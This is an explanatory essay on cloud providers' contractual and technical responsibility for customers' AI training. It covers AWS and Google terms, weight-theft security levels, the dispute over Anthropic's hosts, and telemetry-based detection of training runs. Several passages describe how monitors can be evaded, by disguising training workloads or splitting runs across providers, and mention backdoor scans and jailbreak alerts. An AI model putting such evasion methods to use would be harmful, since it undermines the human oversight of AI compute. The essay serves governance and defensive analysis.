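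Neither the cap nor the indemnity reduces what the hospital can claim. The hospital never signed the agreement, so the cap does not bind it, and the indemnity only lets AWS recover its loss from the developer afterwards. If the developer goes bankrupt, AWS bears whatever loss it cannot recover. A provider that rents to small, poorly funded developers therefore takes a risk its contract cannot remove, if courts are willing to hold it liable.

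The standard indemnity has no exception for losses that AWS's negligence helped to cause, although it applies only to the extent that the law permits. Under indemnity and liability terms that AWS revised in September 2025, customers in the European Union do not have to indemnify AWS for losses caused by its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, and the liability cap does not protect either party from the consequences of such conduct. Some Australian consumers and small businesses have a similar exception to the indemnity. None of these exceptions covers ordinary negligence.

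Google's terms would probably lead to a similar result. According to ConductAtlas, a website that summarises companies' terms, Google Cloud's customers indemnify Google against third-party claims arising from their data, applications or projects, or from breaches of its acceptable-use policy. Google's terms for US government buyers limit the indemnity to claims arising from the customer's materials or prohibited use. This is narrower than AWS's indemnity, which covers claims about any use of its services. The difference might not help the developer much, since a claim about its model would probably arise from its own data or project.

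These terms generally also apply to developers who rent Google's machines through an independent reseller (Google, 2026). Microsoft and specialist AI clouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda have their own contracts, which might not contain the same clauses.

### A power to stop the run, but no duty

Suppose that on day 12 of the run, someone warns AWS that the developer is training its model to attack hospitals. Under the customer agreement, AWS may suspend the developer immediately on notice if it reasonably determines that the developer's use poses a security risk to any third party, or could expose AWS or anyone else to liability. The developer would still have to pay any fees it incurred during the suspension. AWS can also end the agreement without giving a reason, but only with 30 days' notice, and the developer would have finished training by then.

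These clauses allow AWS to act but do not require it to. The acceptable-use policy likewise provides only that AWS "may investigate" suspected violations. AWS could therefore ignore the warning without breaching these provisions, and could still enforce them later. AWS takes a similar approach more explicitly in the terms of its public website, which do not govern rented machines. There, it reserves "the right but not the obligation to monitor" activity.

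AWS has also promised not to access customers' content except where necessary to maintain or provide the services or to comply with the law. The customer agreement prevails if it conflicts with the acceptable-use policy, so the policy's right to investigate does not clearly allow AWS to open the developer's training data. However, the *Service Terms* require customers to provide information about their content that AWS reasonably requests to check their compliance.

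Google claimed a broader right in an older version of its terms for India, which let it review a customer's applications and data when it investigated a possible violation (Google, 2020). It too reserved a right to investigate without accepting a duty to do so. ConductAtlas's summary of Google's terms also describes a right to suspend services if a customer does not resolve an acceptable-use violation within 24 hours.

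A 2021 case shows how a provider may come to use such powers. The Washington Post found that AWS was hosting an Islamic State propaganda website that celebrated a suicide bombing in Kabul. According to ITPro's *AWS to expand Trust and Safety team amid fight against harmful content*, the site later went offline for violating the acceptable-use policy. AWS said that it acts quickly when it receives reports of potential violations. Relying on reports can work for a website that any journalist can read, but a training run is not public, so outsiders usually have nothing to report until the developer publishes the model.

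By then, suspension achieves little. If the developer stores the weights on AWS and AWS reasonably believes that they violate the law or its terms, AWS can ask the developer to remove them and can disable access if the developer does not comply within two business days. If the content is illegal, AWS can act without prior notice. But it cannot recover copies people have already downloaded.

The difference between a power and a duty could matter to the hospital's lawsuit. The customer agreement gives outsiders no general right to enforce it, so the hospital probably could not sue AWS for breaking even a firm promise to investigate. Still, such a promise would help the hospital argue that AWS had taken on the job of stopping dangerous runs and done it badly. Without one, the hospital would have to persuade a court that the general law required AWS to use a power that the contract left optional.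 The warning on day 12 would help, because AWS could not claim ignorance after that. The hospital would also have to show that stopping the run would have prevented the attack, and AWS could reply that the gang would have used another model.

Replacing this optional power with a strict duty to investigate would give AWS a reason to pry into the work of innocent customers, and perhaps to suspend them on weak evidence to protect itself. But the shared-responsibility model is usually justified by the principle that whoever controls something has a duty to answer for it. AWS has a form of control because it can cut off a customer's machines, yet under these contract terms it owes no corresponding duty to outsiders.

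### Fine-tuning through a managed service

AWS has much more control than in the original example if the developer fine-tunes an existing model on Amazon Bedrock, AWS's managed service for using and adapting AI models. The developer supplies the training files and AWS runs the training. According to AWS's *Providing secure access, usage, and implementation for generative AI model customization*, Bedrock keeps the resulting model in storage that AWS controls. The *Service Terms* forbid customers from extracting the weights of models in AWS's AI services, so the developer could not publish the weights without breaking the contract. The gang would have to reach the model through a service that AWS can switch off.

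The division of tasks changes less. The developer still chooses the data, and AWS advises the developer to restrict access to the training files, encrypt them, and set alerts for sensitive information or jailbreak prompts in them. AWS also recommends Macie, a tool that finds sensitive data in stored files. This guidance covers stolen data, poisoned data and attacks on the model, but it doesn't cover checking whether fine-tuning has given the model a dangerous ability.

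The developer can also train a model elsewhere and import it into Bedrock. AWS strongly recommends the Safetensors file format for imports because files in Pickle, another common format, can contain code that runs when someone loads them. Following this advice helps protect the computer that loads the model, but it doesn't protect a hospital that someone attacks with the model's help.

AWS watches more closely for misuse on its managed services. The *Service Terms* allow it to use automated systems on Bedrock to detect harmful content. But AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* makes the customer responsible for what its users enter and what the model produces. AWS has promised not to access a customer's fine-tuned model except as necessary to provide or maintain Bedrock or to comply with the law. It can therefore look for harmful requests and answers without taking responsibility for evaluating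 the model.

AWS does more to detect misuse when customers build on Amazon's own models. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported in December that Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of Amazon's Nova models, let customers combine their data with Amazon's and came with an AI safety toolkit. Once a customer deploys such a model on SageMaker, AWS's machine-learning platform, AWS runs automated detection rather than only stating that it may. According to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*, classifiers check the model's use for harmful content, but no person reviews the inputs or outputs. The general customer agreement has no similar arrangement for a developer that runs its own model on a rented virtual machine.

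AWS accepts more liability for copyright than for physical harm or cyberattacks. Under the *Service Terms*, AWS defends customers against claims that the output of certain AI services infringes someone's intellectual property, with no cap on what it will pay. A customer that fine-tunes a model loses this protection if the infringement would not have happened without the fine-tuning. ConductAtlas recorded a further change to the terms in October 2026 that extended the protection to another service.

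AWS makes no comparable promise to cover attacks or injuries. Under its terms, its AI services are not intended for operating hazardous environments or critical systems that could cause death or serious injury, and customers are responsible for any liability from such uses.

### Listing the model in a catalogue

The developer could instead offer its model through a cloud provider's catalogue, where other customers choose models for their applications. The developer may then become a seller with its own contract. For example, the AI company AI21 Labs sells its models through Bedrock. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, such models may come with the seller's licence terms. AWS treats them as third-party content and gives no warranty for them under its general agreement.

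Microsoft says it checks the "highest-visibility models" before listing them on Azure AI Foundry, its platform for building AI applications. It looks for hidden malware, software vulnerabilities, backdoors, and signs of tampering or corruption. A backdoor in this sense might let the model run unwanted code or open network connections. Each model's information page shows whether Microsoft has scanned the model. For R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Microsoft also had experts examine the source code and red teams attack the system.

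Microsoft says these checks protect against models that might compromise a customer's AI system or Microsoft's own infrastructure. A model that gives good advice on breaking into hospitals could pass all four scans, because it could be free of malware and tampering. The team that examined DeepSeek R1 may also have tested for harmful abilities, but Microsoft says only that the aim was to find "any potential issues".

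A little-known developer's model might not even get the basic scans, since Microsoft promises them only for prominent models. Microsoft warns that no scan can detect everything. It advises customers to rely above all on their own trust in the model's maker and to test any model as part of their complete system. In the example, that leaves the small developer and the customers who choose its model to judge whether it is safe.

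A catalogue listing can also affect who can notice misuse. Microsoft hosts the models in its catalogue on its own servers and does not give their developers access to customers' inputs and outputs. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means the developer could not see the gang using its model to plan an attack. On Bedrock, AWS may share information about customers' use with a model's developer, generally without the content.

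Other arrangements let the model's maker see more of what customers do. Through Claude Platform on AWS, customers use models from the AI company Anthropic, which processes their content outside AWS under its own usage policy. A model's maker may therefore be well placed to detect and report misuse under one arrangement but have little ability to do so under another.

### Whether the providers' own safety frameworks apply

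Amazon, Microsoft and Google also develop their own AI models, and each has published a framework for handling severe risks from highly capable models. Amazon evaluated its Nova Premier model for critical risks under its Frontier Model Safety Framework. But AWS's customer agreement and its terms for AI services do not require customers to follow this framework, nor do they require AWS to evaluate a customer's model before release.

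A model trained on 1,024 H100s in a month might be too modest to count as a frontier model even if Amazon had trained it. But a developer could use the same chips to fine-tune a much larger model with public weights, and the result could be far more capable than anything the developer could build from scratch. The rental terms would still not require an evaluation under Amazon's framework.

Amazon's models are harder to separate from customers' models in Nova Forge, because the customer starts with a model that Amazon built. SiliconANGLE reported that customers could begin with Nova 2 Lite, the smallest of the Nova 2 models, so an evaluation of Nova Premier would not cover their starting point. Even a thorough evaluation of Nova 2 Lite could miss abilities the model later gained from a customer's data. Someone would have to test the finished model, and the AWS terms described here do not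 require anyone to do so.

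## Who must keep a trained model from being stolen?

Suppose the small developer keeps its weights private and sells access to the model. The gang then has to steal the weights before it can run the model without restrictions. The shared-responsibility model already covers such a theft, and suits it well because both the provider and the developer want to prevent it. The hospital also benefits from their work.

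Someone who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it and can run it for little money. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model of that generation would have cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights.

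### Dividing the protections

Oracle, which also rents out cloud machines, applies the ordinary IaaS division to AI models on one of its blogs. Besides the weights, the customer has to secure the interface through which people use the model, and the deployment itself, so that nobody tampers with the model on the way. Google Cloud divides the work similarly in its guidance on AI workloads. Combining these accounts with CoSAI's gives roughly the following picture:

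| Layer | Who protects it on rented machines | What could happen if the protection fails |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings and chips | Provider | An intruder reaches a machine that is running the model |
| Isolation between customers | Provider | Another customer reads the developer's data |
| The provider's staff | Provider | An employee misuses access that the developer cannot see |
| Encryption keys | Provider runs the key store; developer decides who may use the keys | Someone with a key decrypts the stored weights |
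| Accounts and permissions | Developer | Someone logs in as an employee who has access |
| Code that runs the model | Developer | A flaw in the program lets an outsider copy the weights |

A failure in any row can make good work in the others useless. RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories, and warns that extra spending against one category does not make up for a gap in another. If a developer's employee gives away a password, a thief can log in from another country and bypass the provider's guards. A weakness on the provider's side can also expose the weights, even if the developer manages its passwords perfectly. In 2023, for example, intruders used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read customers' email.

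The developer can also undo the provider's work by keeping a second copy of the model elsewhere, where the provider's data centre security doesn't protect it. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though this was becoming less common.

Some of the developer's duties are easy to miss because they depend on defaults. On Google's Vertex AI platform, logs of changes to settings are always on, but the developer has to enable logs of who reads its data. Without them, the developer may have no record of a theft. Google also advises customers to give each program only the permissions it needs. A program that only reads training data, for example, should not be able to administer all of the company's storage.

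The developer has more at stake than the provider. A theft could damage the provider's reputation, but the standard liability cap would keep the developer from recovering the value of the weights.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to give developers and governments a common way to describe how secure a model is. Each level is based on the attackers a system should be able to stop, and it includes all the measures of the levels below it.

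| Level | Attackers the system should stop | Examples of measures at the data centre |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A cloud provider's ordinary data centre |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | Guards, and a log of visitors |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Routine searches for unauthorized devices |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Confidential computing, and hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
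| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, and supervised access for everyone |

RAND offers these measures as rough minimums, not as a compliance standard. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a determined major state.

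RAND addressed its recommendations to AI developers, but a developer that rents its machines cannot carry out many of them itself. It needs the provider's help at every level, since even SL1 relies on the provider's building, but at the lower levels the provider's normal service may be enough. From SL3 upwards, the developer increasingly needs the provider to do things it might not do for other customers, such as searching the premises for hidden devices. RAND says SL4 may require changes to how data centres are set up.

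At SL5, the arrangement hardly resembles cloud computing. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve this level and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since published a first draft of what SL5 would involve, working with data-centre operators and developers' security staff. They belong to a non-profit task force that wants leading developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

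Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, the weights stay in an enclosed system in a single building, on a network with no outside connection. Physical limits on the system's outgoing bandwidth should prevent anyone from removing the weights even if other defences fail. Two authorised people must be present in the secure area at all times, and anyone without the highest clearance, including a vendor's staff, needs a continuous escort. Thiergart and colleagues admit that these limits might make it infeasible to train a model across several sites.

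These demands conflict with the pooled machines and undisclosed locations of ordinary cloud computing. An SL5 developer has to know which building holds its weights and who may enter it. It also has to request security measures early, because Thiergart and colleagues chose ones that take years to plan, such as new buildings and chips with different security features. They leave open whether private companies can vet employees well enough without government help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, published by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

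A competitor might also want the methods and know-how that improve AI systems, and guarding the weights does not protect these. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five-level approach to them. An employee can pass on some of them in a short conversation, so the provider's control of the building protects them much less than it protects a large file of weights.

### The dispute over Anthropic's hosts

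It can be hard to say what a developer has promised when other companies hold its weights, as with Anthropic, whose Claude models run in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic must adopt stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. In May 2025, it activated a set called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) when it released Claude Opus 4. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), these safeguards are meant to make catastrophic misuse harder and to keep outsiders from obtaining the weights. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

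In the 2025 policy, Anthropic committed to being "highly protected" against most attempts to steal the weights, including attempts by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate espionage teams and employees. It excluded both state programs that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten other groups with resources comparable to a state's. On 14 May, about a week before it announced ASL-3, it also excluded "sophisticated insiders", who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. The policy still applied to models on a cloud partner's machines, where the safeguards might differ, and Anthropic had to document how those models would meet the standard.

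In November 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion forum LessWrong, argued in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Anthropic was probably breaking its promise to protect model weights from corporate espionage teams (Habryka, 2025). He reasoned that weights can be no more secure than the machines that hold them, and Claude's availability in many cloud regions suggested to him that copies sat in many ordinary data centres. He thought that if a senior executive at Amazon, Google or Microsoft ordered a theft, that company's espionage team could get physical access to a machine and extract the weights without much difficulty. He did not think the exceptions to Anthropic's promise covered these three companies.

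Habryka did not consider such a theft likely. He estimated about a 6% chance that any of the three would think an attempt worth the risk within a year, and he did not call Anthropic's choice reckless. He mainly objected that Anthropic appeared to promise more in its policy than it could deliver.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections everywhere it deployed its models, including in the cloud, and had made no exceptions. He said he could not discuss particular partners. Another Anthropic employee said the May exclusion put Habryka's scenario outside the policy. He also doubted that cloud companies had teams for stealing from partners. At that level of capability, he was mainly worried about individuals and small groups of terrorists.

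Much of the argument then was about the word "insider". Habryka took it to mean people who work for Anthropic, and thought it absurd to apply it to the head of a rival company. The employee thought it could naturally include people at partner companies whom Anthropic had authorised to access the weights, and he believed there were few such people. He later said that, as he understood it, Anthropic was highly protected against hosts' employees who had physical access to the machines but were not authorised to access the weights. He said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls, and promised to push for clearer wording in the next version of the policy.

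Habryka has the better case on the wording. A reader who sees "corporate espionage teams" on a list of attackers would not guess that the executives of three large AI competitors might count as insiders. His claim about the machines is weaker, because he inferred the conditions in the data centres from public information without inspecting them. A commenter who disagreed pointed to AWS's Nitro System, which AWS designed to prevent its own staff from reaching customers' data. The security firm NCC Group had reviewed the system and found no gaps in AWS's claims about this protection. Habryka replied that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. Clinton's silence about partners may be sensible security practice, but it prevents outsiders from checking his assurance.

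The dispute also shows why the shared-responsibility model is difficult to apply to AI. Relying on an auditor's report about the provider's staff works reasonably well for a bank, but Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic and could gain from the weights they are guarding. A criminal group could also bribe a single technician, even if the rival's executives would not use the weights to help terrorists. Anthropic can leave its hosts to guard the building, but Anthropic itself promised that the weights would be protected.

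### What confidential computing would change

Confidential computing could let a developer rely less on the provider's promises. Encryption normally protects weights in storage or moving across a network. But a chip needs the decrypted weights to run the model, and on an ordinary machine the software that controls the host may be able to read them. Confidential computing keeps data in memory encrypted and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the hardware that the host's software cannot access.

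The developer also has to confirm that it is sending its weights to a genuine protected chip, which it does through a procedure called attestation. As the machine starts, the hardware records a fingerprint of the software it loads and signs the record with a secret key built into the chip. The developer releases the key that decrypts the weights only after checking that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches the program it approved. The provider can store and move the encrypted weights but should never be able to read them.

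Google Cloud's service of this kind, Confidential Space, runs on AMD and Intel processors. Google says it protects data and models from "both operators and cloud providers", which presumably includes Google itself. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that the technology was an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 RAND judged that it was not ready for production use.

The products have improved since, but Thiergart and colleagues still find gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, for example, parts of the protection depend on a separate general-purpose processor in the host machine. More importantly for the Anthropic dispute, vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical attacks. Habryka was worried about a technician with time alone beside the machine, and the products offer less protection against that than against an administrator at a keyboard.

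Even with a perfect version, the developer would have to trust several parties. It would depend on the chip maker to design the hardware correctly and keep the signing keys safe. Google and Amazon design some of their own AI chips, and a developer that rents those would be trusting the same company as both host and chip maker. The provider could still switch the machines off. Attestation shows only which program is running, so the weights could still leak through a flaw in a program the developer approved.

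Confidential computing would also shift some work to the developer. The provider has to supply the hardware, but the developer has to choose it, check the attestation and manage the keys. CoSAI makes whoever runs the model responsible for using isolated or confidential environments, and on rented virtual machines that is the developer. Confidential computing would also make it harder for a provider to see what its customers are training.

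### What small and large developers can get

A small developer gets a good deal of protection by renting from a cloud provider, including physical security that a company with ten employees could hardly match. RAND observes that organisations gain various protections from modern platforms and cloud providers, and advises those at SL1 to use existing security products instead of inventing their own. Google recommends its key management and confidential virtual machines in general guidance for customers, so these tools are not reserved for its largest clients.

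The higher security levels favour large developers. Heavy users have more bargaining power, and a developer that fills whole data centres can presumably ask for its own secure area. It may also be able to influence the design of future chips, which Thiergart and colleagues consider necessary for SL5. They thank security executives from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others. A customer renting 1,024 chips for a month is very unlikely to persuade a provider to rebuild part of a data centre.

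A model's danger does not depend on the size of its developer. If a small developer fine-tuned a powerful public model into something that could help with serious attacks, the weights might need SL4 protection that the developer could neither build nor persuade its provider to supply. The developer could then look for a better-protected host or delete the weights.

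## Can a cloud provider see what a customer is training?

If responsibility follows control, a provider can fairly be held responsible only for what it can notice and stop. In the earlier example, AWS could suspend the small developer's training run on day 12 because someone had warned it about what the developer was building. Without a warning, AWS would have to find out itself.

A provider might learn about a training run from three kinds of information. Billing and identity records show who rents which machines and for how long. Technical signals, such as network traffic and power use, show how hard the machines are working and in what pattern. The third kind is the content of the run, which consists of the training data, the code and the weights. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) studied providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to find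 out what providers already collect.

| Information | Does the provider usually have it? | What the provider can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and billing records | Yes | Who claims to be renting, and how large a run the machines could have completed |
| Power use, and traffic between machines | Yes | Whether the work looks like training |
| Activity of each chip and its memory | Some providers do | The same in more detail, and roughly how much computing took place |
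| Data, code and weights | No, by design | What the developer is teaching the model |

Even a customer that gives a false name or address can hardly falsify the number of chips on its bill, because the provider supplies the chips.

### What the bill shows about size

A cloud provider can roughly estimate the size of a training run from the customer's bill alone. It multiplies the chips' combined top speed by the rental time and by utilisation, the share of that speed the chips actually reach. This gives an estimate of the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. Utilisation is well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other.

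An H100's top speed is about 989 trillion operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At 40% utilisation, the developer's 30-day run comes to:

1,024 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP

That is about 1% of the 10²⁶ FLOP at which a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report a training run. The estimate is also an upper limit for any single model, because the developer could have used the same chips to train several smaller models, or to run a finished one for its users, and the bill would look the same. Heim and colleagues suggest narrowing the estimate with hardware measurements, such as counts of the instructions each chip has executed.

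Now suppose that another customer rents eight H100s for one day and fine-tunes a capable model that somebody else has published:

8 chips × 989 × 10¹² operations per second × 0.40 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

This job is 3,840 times smaller, and at the $3 per chip-hour assumed earlier, it costs $576 instead of about $2.2 million. But a day is long enough to change a model substantially. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for every token, so the customer could train a model with 30 billion weights on about 1.5 billion tokens of new text, roughly a billion words. The model would keep most of the abilities that the original developer paid for, but the customer's bill would not show any of that earlier computing.

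A job's size is therefore a poor guide to its danger when the customer starts from a capable model. A provider that set its threshold low enough to flag this job would have to investigate everyone who rents an ordinary eight-chip machine for a day. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that size also becomes less informative over time, even for models trained from scratch, because better algorithms reduce the computing needed to reach a given level of ability.

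### Recognising training from technical signals

A provider could hardly overlook the larger run. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard et al., 2026) cites a measured peak of 8.4 kilowatts for a server with eight H100s during training. The developer's 1,024 chips would fill 128 such servers, which together would draw up to about 1.1 megawatts.

The pattern of power use can also help a provider distinguish training from running a finished model. When many chips train one model together, they process a batch of data, calculate how each weight should change, exchange their results and update the model. They typically repeat this cycle about once a second, and their power use dips each time they stop to exchange results. Chips running a finished model don't update its weights, and their power use is less regular because users' requests arrive and finish at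 different times.

In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought providers could probably use such patterns to recognise large training runs. Researchers had already built software that distinguished different kinds of AI work with 95% accuracy, but they had mostly run the test jobs themselves on a few types of machine. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if a false alarm meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

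Three studies tested the idea with readings taken at different distances from the chip. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings built into Nvidia's chips, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, with 10 million readings a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a power meter for an entire data centre.

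| Source of the readings | What the researchers tested | Main result | Result against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the chip | 1,404 runs on nine chip models, including 421 disguised runs | 98.2% accuracy, with false alarms on 3.06% of other work | 43–87% recognised |
| Probe on one chip's power cables | 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI jobs | 97% accuracy in separating training, running a model and non-AI work | 48–88% recognised, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
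| Meter for a whole data centre | Simulated power use in five-minute periods | At least 96% of training recognised, with 1% false alarms | As little as 27% recognised in five minutes, but 87% of runs within a day |

Even with these low error rates, a large provider would get many false alarms because it would make so many checks. At a rate of 3.06%, 10,000 checks on machines doing other work would produce about 306 false alarms. A provider can demand stronger evidence before it flags a customer, but it will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to accept missing more training to avoid bothering legitimate customers, while a regulator looking for secret training might prefer more false alarms to more missed training.

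A customer can alter its work to make training harder to recognise, but doing so usually wastes computing. The four methods that Gargiulo and Kulp tried slowed training by 28% to 69%. The method that worked best against the simulated data-centre meter needed 93% more computing to reach the same result in a small experiment. On a $2.2 million run, that would add about $2 million to the cost.

The provider also needs readings it can trust. On a virtual machine, the provider controls the host software, which gives it some protection against a customer who tampers with the readings. Some customers instead rent the whole physical server and control all the software on it. The provider still controls the network and the power supply, so a meter outside the server becomes more attractive. A probe on the power cables requires physical access to the machine, which is a serious obstacle for a foreign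 inspector but little obstacle for a provider working in its own building.

The whole-building meter is the least proven of the three. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real data centre and had to create their own model of how power use varies when AI models serve users. Their method also detects a regular rhythm rather than training itself, so other repetitive work could trigger it. In the simulation, one job used 90% of the AI equipment's peak power, whereas the example run would account for only about 1% of the load in a 100-megawatt data centre, and the one-day fine-tune for less than 0.01%. To find either, a provider would have to meter much smaller groups of machines.

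Readings from the chips are more promising for small jobs. Rahman and Tajdari's tests included fine-tuning and used machines with up to eight data-centre chips. They recognised at least 99.6% of the training that was spread across several chips, even when they had disguised it. So a provider could probably tell that the customer with eight H100s was training something.

But a provider seldom needs to know whether a customer is training a model, because training is legal and common, and a developer that rents 1,024 linked H100s has probably told the sales staff what they are for. The signals are most useful when a customer lies, for example by describing a training run as video rendering.

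### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that providers help regulate the most capable AI systems as securers, record keepers, verifiers and enforcers. They compare providers with banks, which must identify their customers, keep records and act against illicit payments.

The role of securer is close to the existing shared-responsibility model. As a record keeper, the provider would retain information, most of which it already collects, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to the people who trained it. These records could matter a great deal if someone had released the model anonymously, but would add little if the developer had published it under its own name.

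A provider acting as a verifier checks what customers claim. A customer might declare what it intends to do with a large group of chips, and the provider would compare the declaration with the bill and the technical signals and ask questions if they did not match. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could measure the size of a run and could probably verify a customer's identity and recognise large-scale training. They did not think a provider could check which data a customer had used, or whether it had tested the model, without looking at the customer's files.

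A provider acting as an enforcer refuses to supply machines or withdraws them. Providers can already close an account easily, but singling out one dangerous model among several that a customer runs is much harder, because they generally cannot tell from outside which model a machine is running.

Heim and colleagues would apply these checks only to customers who use enough computing power to build the most advanced models, which in 2024 meant tens of thousands of chips. This limit would keep the work manageable and spare most customers from scrutiny, but it would also exclude the eight-chip fine-tune and probably the developer's 1,024-chip run. Either could produce the model that the gang uses against the hospital.

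### Managed services

A provider sees far more when it runs the AI model itself. Users' questions and the model's answers pass through the provider's software on a managed AI service, whereas they stay inside the customer's system on a rented virtual machine. On its Foundry service, Microsoft analyses both questions and answers for harmful content and for patterns that suggest a customer is violating the company's code of conduct. AWS uses similar automated abuse detection on Bedrock.

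People may also read some of the material. According to an older version of Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service*, reviewers were authorised employees who looked up data one request at a time, after a manager had approved their access. Customers with highly confidential data may not want this or may have no right to allow it. Microsoft lets eligible customers apply for modified monitoring, but warns that abuse detection may be less accurate without human review. It still notifies these customers of possible abuse and may interrupt their service if they do not respond.

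The provider and the customer also see different parts of the same misuse. Suppose the gang is one of 50,000 users of a coding assistant that a software company has built on Microsoft's service. Microsoft's abuse monitoring covers the company's use as a whole. Microsoft offers customers a separate tool that ranks individual users by how abusive they appear, but it works only if the company sends an identifier for each user. Microsoft might notice requests about breaking into a hospital, but only the company could work out whose account they came from.

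As on Bedrock, this monitoring does not test what a newly fine-tuned model can do, although a provider that does the fine-tuning is in a good position to do so.

The provider owns the hardware for both managed services and rented machines, so ownership does not explain the difference between them. On rented machines without confidential computing, the main barrier is the provider's promise not to look.

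### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2025, Microsoft had to investigate a customer whose files it had promised not to open. In early August, The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. The best evidence was in the customer's files. The allegations concerned stored data and AI services rather than training, but AWS would face the same difficulty in investigating a suspicious training run.

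Microsoft's standard terms prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and on 15 August it announced a review. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, reported on the review to employees on 25 September (Dawn, *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review*, 2025). In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Smith said the company never accessed the Israeli defence ministry's content and instead relied on its own business records, including financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages.

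These records supported parts of the newspaper's account and included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of Azure storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft then disabled certain subscriptions, including some storage and AI services, but continued its cybersecurity work for Israel. The review was still open when Smith wrote. In October, Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups published a letter urging Microsoft to suspend all business that contributed to grave abuses by the Israeli military and other government bodies.

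Microsoft found enough evidence to act without reading any customer files, but it knew where to look because journalists had told it. Smith thanked The Guardian for its reporting, which drew partly on outside sources with information that Microsoft "could not access in light of our customer privacy commitments". Storage records alone would probably not have raised suspicion, since a huge archive of phone calls looks much like a huge archive of films in those records.

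Microsoft also acted late. It announced its decision about seven weeks after the first article, but Unit 8200 appeared to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of that article, according to a later Guardian report quoted by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources told The Guardian that the unit planned to transfer the data to AWS. Neither the Israeli military nor Amazon responded to the newspaper's request for comment. If those sources were right, the main effect of switching off Microsoft's services was to move the customer to another provider.

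### What a provider still cannot see

Microsoft was limited by a promise, which a company can change and a government can sometimes override. Encryption is a firmer barrier. If the developer uses confidential computing and it works as intended, the provider cannot read the data, code or weights in memory, even if a court orders it to. The provider can still count the chips and hours used and measure power use and the volume of network traffic.

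The same technology might eventually let a customer prove something about its work without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use protected hardware to show that it had run a particular safety test or left a particular dataset out of training. In 2024, these methods still needed full validation in real data centres. They would also require the developer's cooperation, and a developer with something to hide would have little reason to use them voluntarily.

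A customer can also split a training run among several providers. If it rented 256 chips from each of four companies, each company would see only its quarter of the run, about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Heim and colleagues expected this to be difficult for the very largest models, because a developer might need more than ten providers to keep each share below a well-chosen threshold, and few companies had enough chips to offer.

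New training methods have since made it easier to split a training run, because they let separate groups of chips work for longer before exchanging results. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) reports that when developers trained a model called INTELLECT-1 over the internet, the groups synchronised only once every 38 minutes. The paper warns that providers will struggle to detect split runs unless they share information, although it is uncertain how often anyone will attempt such runs. Sharing would also give competitors details of customers' work, which might breach competition law.

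Some proposed remedies do not depend on what a provider sees. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends chip tracking, forensic accounting, whistleblowing and compulsory registration of computing clusters above a certain speed or memory size. An employee who knew about all four rentals could reveal what no single provider could work out.

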